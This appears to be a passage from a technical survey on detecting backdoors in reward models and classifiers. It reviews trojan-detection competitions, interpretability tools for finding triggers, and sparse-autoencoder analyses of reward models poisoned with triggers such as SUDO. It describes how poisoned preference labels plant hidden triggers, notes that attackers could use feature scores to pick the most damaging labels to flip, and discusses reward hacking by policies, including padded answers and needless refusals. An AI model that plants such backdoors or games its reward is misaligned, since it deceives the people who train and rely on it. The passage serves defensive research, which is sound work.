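| Final round: detect evasive trojans | AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 networks, half of them with trojans made by one of the best methods from the evasion track. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.60 on these networks and the other two baseline detectors performed at chance, but two teams achieved an AUC of 1.0. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may not evade new ones.

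The winning entries in both detection tracks analysed the weights directly. One calculated simple statistics for each layer and trained a simple model on them. This surprised the organisers, who took it as a sign that planting a trojan without substantially changing the weights may be difficult. But the entrants had two advantages that a defender with one suspect reward model lacks. They could learn from hundreds of labelled networks made by the same methods as the test networks, and most winners used a different approach for each kind of network.

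Locating the trigger was much harder than detecting it. Location was scored as the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover together. For two patches of the same size, a score of 28.4% means they share about 44% of their area. Mazeika and colleagues note that a perfect score may be unrealistic, because an attack can accidentally create other working triggers. But they trained the networks to respond only to the intended trigger, so this probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

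A team can therefore be almost certain that a model has a trojan and still have only a rough idea of the trigger. That would be enough to reject a downloaded reward model, but a team with its own poisoned dataset still wouldn't know which pairs to remove.

The challenge ran again in 2023. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on language models, some of which used planted sentences from that year's trojan detection track.

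### What a reward-model benchmark would need

None of TrojAI's 27 rounds or the 2022 challenge's tracks required detectors to scan a reward model. Reese and colleagues list training from human feedback among the areas the programme had little opportunity to explore.

The round on game-playing agents was the closest to a test on reward models. Each agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The testers trained the trojaned agents with a reward that reversed when the trigger appeared, so that lava became the goal. The successful detector examined the agents in ordinary situations, without the trigger. In clean agents, but not in trojaned ones, nearby lava counted against moving towards it. Perhaps a poisoned reward model also reacts more weakly to harmful content on ordinary prompts. But the comparison is loose, because the detector examined agents that choose moves, not the reward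 function that trained them.

A benchmark for reward models would need many pairs of clean and poisoned models, built from several language models and preference datasets. Each clean model should be trained on as many wrong labels as its poisoned counterpart, but with no link between those labels and a trigger. Otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising models trained on noisy data.

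The attacks would also need to vary. Some should reverse the model's judgement of harmlessness, and others a different judgement, such as the preference for short answers that RankPoison targets. Triggers should include ordinary question words and writing styles as well as strange strings like SUDO. Poisoning rates should start at 0.5% or lower, and the organisers should keep the weak backdoors and report their results separately. The hidden test set should contain at least one type of attack that is missing from the training set, because TrojAI's detectors often failed when conditions changed.

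Scoring would need more than AUC. If a detector outputs a trigger, the organisers should also count how many rankings that trigger reverses in the poisoned model and in its clean counterpart.

To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models, the organisers would need to test it on about 300 of them and get no false alarms. At 7 billion parameters and two bytes per parameter, those models would take up 4.2 terabytes, more than the 3.3 terabytes of all TrojAI's official models. Smaller reward models would make a test of this size practical, but weight analysis works better on small models, so the results might overstate how well it works on larger ones.

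## Interpretability tools tested on trojans in an image classifier

TrojAI mainly scored detectors on whether they could distinguish a trojaned model from a clean one. A team that has to clean its training data also needs to know what the trigger is. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether interpretability tools help people find the trigger. They planted 12 trojans in one image classifier, using triggers that most people would recognise, and asked survey participants to identify the triggers from the tools' output. Because the researchers had planted the trojans, they could check the tools' output against known answers. Explanations of a neural network are usually hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the network has learned.

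The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues implanted three types of trojan in it by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type | How they poisoned an image | Triggers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture onto it and changed the label | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
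| Style | Redrew the whole image in another image's style and changed the label | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Changed only the label of a photo that already contained the object | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

Each patch or style trojan used about one poisoned image in 3,000, and each natural-feature trojan used about one in 1,500. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and the other half worked only on images from one class. For instance, the green star made the classifier label wallets as orangutans. The natural-feature trojans are the most similar to RankPoison, in which the attacker can swap labels but can't edit the prompts.

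### Highlighting a trigger and generating one

An attribution tool, also called a saliency tool, takes one input and estimates how much each part of it contributed to the output. A good tool would highlight a green star in an image of a wallet with the star on it, but without the star it can only show which parts of the wallet mattered. The tool therefore needs an input that already contains the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may not have one.

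Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution tools this advantage. They ran each tool on 100 images with planted patches and measured how well its heat map matched the patch's position. They compared the tools with an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture and ignores the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

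Feature-synthesis tools start from the model and construct an image that pushes it towards a chosen output, so they don't need an example of the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods:

- TABOR, which adds further constraints to the Neural Cleanse search;
- four versions of feature visualisation, which generates a picture that strongly activates one neuron, either the target class's output or a neuron inside the network;
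- adversarial patches, which optimise the pixels of a patch to work on many images and in many positions;
- robust feature-level adversaries, which adjust the internal activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, so that the patch is more likely to look like a real object.

They also built two variants of the last method. One fine-tunes the generator itself to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a large collection of real images for those that the classifier represents most like the synthetic patches, then keeps the ones that fool it best.

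The researchers did not use any of these tools to determine whether the model had a trojan. They gave each tool the target class and, for trojans limited to one class of image, the source class. A defender without that information would have to repeat the search for all 1,000 classes and decide which results looked suspicious.

### What people recognised

For each trojan, survey participants saw ten pictures from a tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The survey had 1,000 participants. A separate group of 100 saw each tool's pictures, and another group saw the pictures from all nine tools.

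No single tool helped people identify more than half of the triggers. The combined pictures did best, with 49% according to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, though their lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant. If participants guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, a score of 49% means they recognised about 42% of the triggers.

No tool worked on the style trojans, even though the researchers let TABOR alter the whole image for these. Pictures of neurons inside the network were less useful than pictures of the target class's output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a combination of neurons, so a picture of any one neuron shows little of the trigger. Feature analysis is meant to avoid this problem by learning directions that combine many neurons.

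The survey did not measure false alarms, because every set of pictures came from the trojaned model. A separate experiment suggests there could be many. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a smaller ImageNet classifier to look for weaknesses that nobody had planted. They tested 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, and for 963 of them the best real image made the classifier mistake one class for the other at least half the time. Pictures of cats, for instance, made it mistake envelopes for cartons. A person who saw only those pictures might well conclude that an attacker had planted a cat trigger.

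### The SaTML 2024 image competition

The researchers then turned the benchmark into a competition at the same conference as the trigger-finding contest for language models. The goal was to beat the 49% record on the 12 trojans with a new method. For each entry, 100 people judged the pictures or captions it produced. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four ranked entries. Only the winner, from Jieun Yun and colleagues, set a new record.

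The network also contained four secret natural-feature trojans, which entrants could identify by any means. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports their guesses. The headings below give each trigger and the class it produced.

| Entrant | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
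| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | basket (wrong) | chair | potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| Nguyen | spoon | barrel (wrong) | white dog (wrong) | boxing gloves (wrong) |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, although the trojans were weak. The chair trigger worked on only 18% of images, but four of the five entrants still found it. Several wrong guesses were things that a clean classifier might also associate with the target class. For example, barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves are used with punching bags.

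These guesses are better evidence about finding unknown triggers than the survey scores. The organisers had disclosed the other 12 triggers, so entrants could adjust their methods until the pictures looked right, and the survey participants chose from eight options. But the entrants knew that all four secret triggers were natural features. None of the secret trojans was a style trojan, the hardest type, so the competition didn't test whether anyone could find an unknown trigger of that type.

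The methods behind both perfect scores can make use of a clean model. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator, as in the 2023 study, and also looked for differences between the predictions of the trojaned model and a clean one. The other method ranks words instead of generating pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, start with CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, and train a linear layer that converts its representations into the classifier's activation space. A word such as "chair" then becomes a direction v in that space. If g is the gradient of a class's score with respect to the activations, the class's sensitivity to the word is

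sensitivity = g · v

A human expert can look through the highest-ranked words for any that don't belong. To automate this step, Nicolson subtracted a clean ImageNet classifier's sensitivities from those of the trojaned classifier. A clean model is unlikely to associate chairs with salmon, so "chair" should stand out after the subtraction. The method can only find words on its list, which a language model generated when asked for things associated with each ImageNet class.

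### FEUD and the type of trigger

The runner-up was FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), from a TrojAI test team at Carnegie Mellon University. It first searches for a patch that produces the target class, penalizing patches that look like the class itself. A second model then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model uses that description to redraw the patch as a realistic image.

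Reese and colleagues give the results for each trojan. The descriptions below are shortened.

| Trigger | Type | Target class | FEUD's description | People who recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish | Patch | albatross | clownfish in water | 92% |
| Smiley emoji | Patch | bullfrog | yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Green star | Patch | orangutan | green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | goose | fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
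| Sandwich | Natural feature | cellphone | hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Fork | Natural feature | cicada | fork on a plate | 85% |
| Donut | Natural feature | spoonbill | three donuts in a bag | 76% |
| Apple | Natural feature | bucket | blue and green object in someone's hands | 3% |
| Jellybeans | Style | ruler | dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Jaguar | Style | vizsla (a dog breed) | dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
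| Elephant skin | Style | ice cream | plate of food with bananas | 5% |
| Wood grain | Style | capuchin (a monkey) | birds on a branch | 5% |

The average was 45%, with 59% for patches, 63% for natural features and 12.5% for styles, the same as guessing. The strength of the attack doesn't explain the difference, since the elephant skin style worked on every image and the fork, a natural feature, on only 31%. Among the patches, the two that worked on any image scored 82% and 92%, while the two limited to one class scored 17% and 45%. Two trojans of each kind are too few to show that the restriction caused the gap.

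FEUD's design explains some of the misses. Its makers said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision* that its primary goal was to find patches. Moore and Shriver's published code searches by default for patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the planted ones. Such a patch can't reproduce a change to the whole image. When there is no suitable patch to find, the search may produce something that resembles the target class, despite the penalty. That could be why it produced a picture of a dog for the jaguar style, whose target was a breed of dog. But TABOR could change the whole image and still failed on styles, so a larger patch would probably not be enough.

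Realistic pictures can also mislead. Only 3% of people recognised the apple, fewer than would have by guessing, so the pictures must have pointed them towards a wrong answer. Tagade and Rumbelow deliberately put few constraints on their images because strong constraints can produce sensible-looking pictures of things the model never learned. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (2025), which uses a diffusion model to search for triggers, notes that existing search methods can't guarantee that their result is more than an adversarial perturbation.

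### Strings and descriptions instead of pictures

Attribution carries over to text fairly easily. Reese and colleagues describe a test on the SaTML policy with the trigger CalatheaOrnata, which no team in the language-model competition recovered. When a prompt ended in the trigger, the model's attention was significantly higher on the trigger than on the other words, but the researchers had to put the trigger in the prompt first.

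A team that suspects its own annotators already has prompts containing the trigger somewhere in its training data. It could apply occlusion to the reward model by deleting one word of a prompt at a time and checking whether the ranking of the two answers reverses. In a poisoned pair, deleting SUDO should make the refusal rank higher again. With 50-word prompts, each pair takes 100 runs of the model, so a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's takes about 4.3 million runs, somewhat fewer than the search through every single token. Deleting an ordinary word such as "not" would also reverse some rankings, so the team would have to look for a word whose deletion reverses them in many different prompts.

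Synthesis is harder to transfer, because a rough version of a string may not be recognisable in the way a rough picture of a fork is. In the competition that Rando and colleagues ran, the best string for the CalatheaOrnata policy was "primitiveVigentDragakh". A reader can't infer anything about the planted trigger from this string, and a team couldn't use it to search its data for the real one.

Ranking words, as TextCAVs does, would give a defender a readable list. But the simple version that Nicolson and colleagues applied to the classifier's last layer would fail on a reward model, because adding a word's direction v at that layer would change both answers' scores by the same amount. The gap between the scores would therefore have zero sensitivity to every word. The defender would have to work at an earlier layer, before the model has combined the trigger with its judgement of the answers,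 and measure each word's effect on the gap for actual preference pairs.

RankPoison's trigger would also be harder to spot than a natural feature in a photograph, because a preference for longer answers to "How" questions looks reasonable, while labeling a picture a cicada because it contains a fork is obviously wrong. The image results are discouraging for finding triggers that are writing styles, though a writing style may be easier to describe than the texture of elephant skin.

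Reese and colleagues also report a small test of learned features on text. They took a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully" and a clean model, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 12 layers of both. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. Many of the features were understandable, such as those that responded to words about quantity or music. The researchers then compared which features were active on neutral words, such as a year or the name of a city, in texts with and without "playfully". In several layers, the trigger changed the active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. But comparisons between harmless texts showed the same pattern, so they could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan, even though they knew the trigger. They suggest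 using knowledge of the trojan's behaviour to train the autoencoder, but a defender facing an unknown trigger would not have that knowledge.

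## Breaking a reward score into features

Reese and colleagues could not tell how much any feature contributed to the trojan in their question-answering model. This is easier in a reward model because the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the activation's values. A defender can therefore divide the score among features and see which ones raised or lowered it.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

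A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts again. Researchers train it on activations recorded from a finished model, which stays unchanged. For an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The first line, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list z, with one number per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on with some strength. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation. Each column of W_d is the direction d_i of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength z_i, sums the results and adds the constant b_d.

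*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard training loss, which has two parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z_1 + z_2 + …)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, which grows with their strength and is scaled by λ. Suppose that switching on a feature at strength 2 would cut the squared error by 1.5. At λ = 0.5 the feature adds a penalty of 1.0, so using it lowers the total, but at λ = 1 the penalty is 2.0 and the feature stays off. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every z_i tiny and every direction long. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features for each input. The autoencoder in *SAFER*, for example, has 16,384 features and keeps 64 of them.

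Training produces a direction for each feature but does not name it. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can test the resulting description by checking whether a language model can use it to predict which unseen texts activate the feature.

Feature labels can still be imprecise. Zhang and colleagues publish a feature labelled "ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A defender should therefore read the example texts as well as the label.

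### Dividing the score

A typical reward model computes its score as r = w·h + b, where h is the activation just before the output and w is a list of learned weights. Replacing h with its reconstruction plus whatever the reconstruction missed gives

r = z_1(w·d_1) + z_2(w·d_2) + … + constant + w·(h − ĥ)

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) both use this decomposition. The fixed coefficient w·d_i is the change in score per unit of feature i. If activations had only two numbers, with w = (1, −0.5) and d_i = (0.8, 0.6), the coefficient would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

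Here is the burglary example again, with three invented features, a constant of zero and no reconstruction error. Each answer's column lists each feature's strength multiplied by its coefficient.

| Feature | Coefficient | Refusal | Instructions | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines a request | +0.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Harmful advice | −0.5 | 0 | 2 × −0.5 = −1.0 | +1.0 |
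| Clear structure | +0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |

The refusal wins because it declines and because the other answer is harmful, even though the instructions are better organised.

In practice, such a table omits the last term of the formula, w·(h − ĥ), which is the part of the score that no feature explains. If this term is 0.3 for one answer and −0.4 for the other, the features misstate the gap between their scores by 0.7. An ordinary autoencoder's loss treats all directions in h alike, so it penalizes these errors no more than others. Beigi and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, λ(w·h − w·ĥ)², for errors that change the score.

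The autoencoder is trained to minimise average reconstruction error, and a direction that the reward model uses only after a rare trigger adds little to that average, so the autoencoder may never learn it. A defender who has a candidate trigger can check for this by adding up the feature contributions for a pair of responses whose ranking the trigger reverses. If the features still favour the original winner, the reversal comes from the part of the score that the features don't explain.

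The decomposition is also exact only for the activation that the output weights w multiply. At any earlier layer, the features still pass through the rest of the network, so researchers estimate a feature's contribution as z_i(g·d_i), where g is the gradient of the score with respect to that layer's activation. The coefficient g·d_i is no longer fixed, because g changes with the input.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used gradients in this way on a 7-billion-parameter reward model without a known backdoor. They shortlisted 300 of the 32,000 features at a layer, then removed each one in turn to measure its true effect on the score. On later layers, the features were harder to interpret and the autoencoders' reconstructions were less accurate, so the layer with the simplest arithmetic may have the least readable features.

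A large contribution at the end of the network doesn't show where the judgement was computed either. For two ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward models, Nadaf compared how much each block of the network added directly to the score with how much the score changed when that block's activations were replaced with those from the other answer in the pair. The rank correlation between the two measurements, which would be close to 1 if they agreed, averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. For one helpfulness pair, a block in the last layer made the largest direct contribution, but swapping a block in the first layer had the largest effect. The test covered only three pairs per model and examined blocks rather than SAE features, but it is a good reason to remove a suspicious feature and check how the score changes before concluding that the feature is responsible.

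### Why a trigger feature cancels

A feature that responds to SUDO seems the obvious thing to look for. But the two answers in a preference pair share the prompt, and the gap between their scores is

gap = sum over features of (w·d_i) × [ z_i(prompt, chosen) − z_i(prompt, rejected) ]

plus the difference in reconstruction error. If a feature depends only on the prompt, the two strengths in the bracket are equal and its contribution is zero, however large its coefficient. Beigi and colleagues prove that the same holds for any part of their reconstructed reward that depends only on the prompt.

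To find what causes a reversal, the defender can subtract the gap without the trigger from the gap with it. Feature i then contributes

(w·d_i) × { [z_i(p + trigger, chosen) − z_i(p + trigger, rejected)] − [z_i(p, chosen) − z_i(p, rejected)] }

This is zero for a feature that depends only on the trigger, because both square brackets are zero, and for a feature that depends only on the answer, because the two brackets are equal. The whole reversal therefore has to come from features whose response to the answer changes when the trigger is present, or from the reconstruction error.

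In the burglary example, the trigger changed the scores from 2.0 and 0.5 to −1.0 and 1.2. One invented set of features that would do this is:

| Feature | Refusal | Instructions | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three original features | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| SUDO is in the prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Declines, after SUDO | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Harmful advice, after SUDO | 0 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
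| Total | −1.0 | 1.2 | −2.2 |

Deleting the SUDO feature raises both scores by half a point, so the instructions still score higher. The backdoor is in the two features below it. A trigger could also work by switching existing features on or off, without any new ones. Only measurements on poisoned models can show which happens.

The cancellation holds only at the layer that the output weights read. When a pure trigger feature is in an earlier layer, the layers after it can still combine it with the content of the answer. In the gradient estimate, z_i is the same for both answers but g is not, so the feature's contributions differ. Removing a trigger feature from a middle layer might well disable the backdoor, but removing one from the last layer can't.

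Features that combine context and answer also occur naturally, so finding one does not prove an attack. Riggs and Brinkmann found a feature that responds to "No problem", but only after an earlier "Thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised its score without improving the answer. In most cases, removing four related features undid only part of the increase.

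A list of the features with the largest average effect on the score is unlikely to include the backdoor. In the example, the ordinary harmful-advice feature changes one answer's score by 1.0 in every pair, an average of 0.5 per answer. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the harmful-advice-after-SUDO feature changes one answer's score by 1.2 in one pair out of 200, an average of 0.003, so it would rank far below hundreds of harmless features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets and finds that a small number of readable features accounts for most of what the data can predict about people's choices. Those features are useful for describing a dataset, but a backdoor would be in the small remainder they don't account for.

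### Using features to find bad labels

Most feature studies of reward models involve no planted trigger. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* is an exception, as it includes an experiment with a known trigger. *SAFER* is still relevant because it uses features to find wrong labels, and Rando and Tramèr's attack leaves wrong labels in the data.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on activations three quarters of the way through each network. The first stage used every token of a large collection of web text. The second used the safety pairs and only the last token of each sentence, where a network tends to summarise what came before. For each feature, they added up its activations over all chosen answers (h⁺) and all rejected answers (h⁻), and calculated

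s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with h⁺ = 300 and h⁻ = 100 scores 0.4. A feature with equal totals scores 0. Without C, a feature that fired only once, in a chosen answer, would get the maximum score of 1.

The researchers used GPT-4o to rate how closely the highest-ranking features related to safety, and kept 32 that got the highest rating. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o's ratings matched human annotators' ratings more than 80% of the time. The researchers classed features with positive s as safe and those with negative s as unsafe. One safe feature responds to refusals of illegal requests, and one unsafe feature responds to insults.

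The researchers then scored each answer by subtracting the total activation of the unsafe features from that of the safe ones and dividing by the answer's length. The chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score measures how strongly the label favours safety. The researchers removed the pairs with the lowest differences, trained new reward models on the rest and measured their accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a public benchmark.

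| Pairs removed | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30% | 94.86% |
| 4% at random | 92.97% | 94.32% |
| 4% chosen by reward gap | 92.84% | 94.46% |
| 4% chosen by features | 94.20% | 96.46% |

Random removal also improved the 1B model slightly, so part of its gain is probably due to chance. The advantage over random removal is 1.2 points for the 1B model and 2.1 for the 3B model. With 2%, 6%, 8% or 10% of the pairs removed instead, the advantage ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 points. Asking GPT-4o-mini to score the pairs directly helped the 1B model less. An attacker can also use the same scores to find which labels would do the most damage if flipped.

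The published examples show how the method can go wrong. In one pair, a user asks how to use someone's personal information without getting caught, and the chosen answer starts to explain. The pair scores −2.28, and its label does look wrong. In another, a user asks how to poison the atmosphere in a story. The chosen answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses to help with harming living beings. This pair scores −1.39 even though its label is right, because refusals count as safe whether or not they make sense.

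Nobody seems to have tried this on data poisoned with SUDO. The poisoned pairs should score low because their chosen answers are harmful, and the defender wouldn't need to know the trigger. But removing 4% of the dataset takes out only about 1,700 pairs, and there are more than 11,000 others in which an ordinary reward model would probably score the rejected answer above the chosen one. If the poisoned pairs score no lower than those, this would remove only about 15% of the poisoned pairs, leaving about 180 of the 213. RankPoison would be even harder to clean up this way, because its labels favor longer answers and the safety features don't measure length.

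Ranking features by s might expose the backdoor more directly. With 64 of 16,384 features active at a time, the average feature is active in about 0.39% of cases. A feature for harmful advice after SUDO would be active in 0.25% of answers, all of them chosen. If all activations were equally strong, its s would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.39) = 0.39, which is high compared with the top score of 0.59 in *SAFER*. But because s would be positive, the method would classify the feature as safe and count it in the poisoned pairs' favor. A person reading the list might notice that a "safe" feature activates on instructions for burglary. Such mismatches also happen without an attacker, since one of the unsafe features in *SAFER* activates on text about avoiding violence and respecting others.

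Some evidence suggests that these features influence the score. When the researchers multiplied one safety feature by five, the scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and all the reward models were much smaller than Rando and Tramèr's.

### Building the features in

Zhang and colleagues avoid reconstruction error by making the features part of the reward model. Their design, SARM, trains a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a language model, discards the later layers and attaches a single weight w_i to each feature. The score is then exactly

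r = z_1w_1 + z_2w_2 + …

Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the feature weights and the layers below the encoder on ordinary preference pairs. After training, a feature for harmful advice had a weight of −0.00088, and one for calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080. They also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and left the other scores almost unchanged.

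The readable design did not make the model less accurate. The version built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's conventional reward model of similar origin. Replacing the trained encoder with random weights lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features contribute. In a smaller version, the score depended on the autoencoder's position, rising from 36 at layer 7 to 63 at layer 14 and 64 at layer 21.

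A team that trains its own reward model could adopt this design, but it doesn't help with a conventional model that somebody else trained. It probably wouldn't prevent a backdoor either, because the layers below the encoder remain trainable and could learn to activate the calculations feature for harmful answers after SUDO. The table of weights would look normal, and the backdoor would show up only in which features a triggered prompt activates.

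*SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model on features from a Gemma chatbot, including one for untrue remarks. *SteerRM* (2026) compares answers written in different formats to find the features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features in existing reward models. This comparison requires knowing what to vary, and a defender looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know that.

### Reconstructing a reward from a policy

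*IR³* targets reward hacking in cases where the reward model is unavailable. In reward hacking, a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, for instance by padding its answers. Beigi and colleagues give the same prompts to the policy and to the language model it started from. They train a new reward network to pick the policy's answer out of a set that also contains four answers from the original model, then split the new network's score into features.

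In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed reward agreed with the real one on 84–88% of comparisons. It would probably miss a backdoor, though. Unless the prompts include the trigger, the policy never shows the planted behaviour, so the new network has no examples of it to learn from.

To find the features responsible for hacking, Beigi and colleagues need about 100 to 500 examples of it. They note that simply taking the features with the largest contributions on these examples would flag universally important ones, such as helpfulness. They therefore measure how unusual each contribution is:

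H = (average on hacked examples − average on all data) / standard deviation on all data

A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the score on the hacked examples and H is above 2. The table gives the AUC for telling hacked answers from normal ones.

| Kind of hacking | Reward score alone | Simple rule | Suspicious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimised artificial reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
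| Padded answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The formula also shows how much difference a few triggered examples would make. The harmful-advice-after-SUDO feature is on in 0.25% of answers. If it always has the same strength, its H on triggered harmful answers is about 20, ten times the threshold, although its average contribution across all answers is close to zero. But H is computed on one answer at a time, so it can also flag features whose contributions cancel when two answers are compared. A pure SUDO feature with a positive coefficient, on in 0.5% of answers, would have an H of 14 without affecting any ranking. A defender should therefore apply the formula to the difference between two answers' contributions.

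Early work on policies was less successful. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained autoencoders on small Pythia language models before and after reinforcement learning. In one model trained to write positive film reviews, 21 of the 50 features they sampled concerned opinions about films, compared with 13 in the original model. They concluded that this was not enough to give a clear picture of the reward the model had learned.

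"Backdoor adjustment" is a term from causal statistics for removing the influence of a third factor that affects both a supposed cause and its effect, and is unrelated to planted triggers. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies it to reward models that grade each step of a mathematical argument. If annotators tend to give higher marks to steps in a certain style, the model learns to reward the style. The method uses steps that people have labelled to find SAE features linked to such errors, then averages the score over the feature being on and off. A step that scores 0.9 in the favoured style and 0.3 without it would get 0.6 if both cases have equal weight. The "backdoor" is the indirect statistical path from the step through its style to its mark.

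## Detecting a known trigger in a reward model's features

The feature tables in the burglary example were invented. To test whether a real backdoor leaves a recognisable pattern among a reward model's features, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trains a sparse autoencoder on the 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr poisoned at a rate of 10%. This appears to be the most direct test so far of feature analysis on a backdoored reward model.

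The researchers took 2,312 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic's test data. The poisoned model ranked 73.9% of them correctly, and inserting SUDO reversed 92.5% of those rankings, or 1,580 pairs. They built a second set from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, by pairing the best answer to each question with a poor answer from a Llama model. In this set, SUDO reversed 96.9% of the correct rankings, or 665 pairs.

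The TruthfulQA figure is surprising, because Rando and Tramèr poisoned only harmlessness pairs. Adding SUDO switches the model's preference from "California" to "Georgia" as the state that produces the most peaches. The model seems to have learned a general reversal of its preferences, so a defender who tested a judgement other than harmlessness would still have noticed this backdoor. That won't be true of every backdoor, since RankPoison's "How" trigger reversed preferences about length but not about harmlessness.

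### Features compared with raw activations

The detector decides whether a preference pair is an ordinary one or one that SUDO has reversed. It works in four steps:

1. Run the reward model on the prompt with each answer, and record the activations at layer 12 for every token of the answer.
2. Convert each activation into 16,384 features, and average each feature over the answer's tokens.
3. Subtract the rejected answer's averages from the chosen answer's, and drop the minus signs.
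4. Feed the 16,384 differences into a small neural network that outputs the probability that the trigger has reversed the pair.

The researchers trained the small network on 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same network on raw activations, skipping the conversion to features in step 2. On the Anthropic data, they also tried a linear probe (a simple classifier that predicts a property directly from raw activations) and a network given only the principal components of the raw activations (their main directions of variation).

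| What the classifier reads | AUC, Anthropic pairs | AUC, TruthfulQA pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, small network | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Raw activations, small network | 0.611 | 0.961 |
| Raw activations, linear probe | 0.593 | not tested |
| Principal components, small network | 0.327 | not tested |

On the Anthropic pairs, the feature classifier was right 92.7% of the time, while the raw-activation classifier was right 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The raw-activation classifier also did well on TruthfulQA, so the trigger is not always hard to detect in raw activations. TruthfulQA answers are often only a few words long, which may leave less ordinary variation to obscure the trigger.

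The autoencoder was probably not trained on the trigger, SUDO. *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the autoencoder's training data as about 16 million tokens of Anthropic's harmlessness data, which does not contain SUDO in its published form. If so, the autoencoder learned the features that revealed SUDO from ordinary conversations.

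### Subtracting before or after the encoder

The paper concludes that the advantage is specific to the sparse features, but the order of the steps could also explain much of it. The feature classifier subtracts one answer from the other after encoding, whereas the raw classifiers subtract the activations directly. Subtraction removes whatever the two answers share, including the presence of the trigger, as the earlier example of clustering differences showed.

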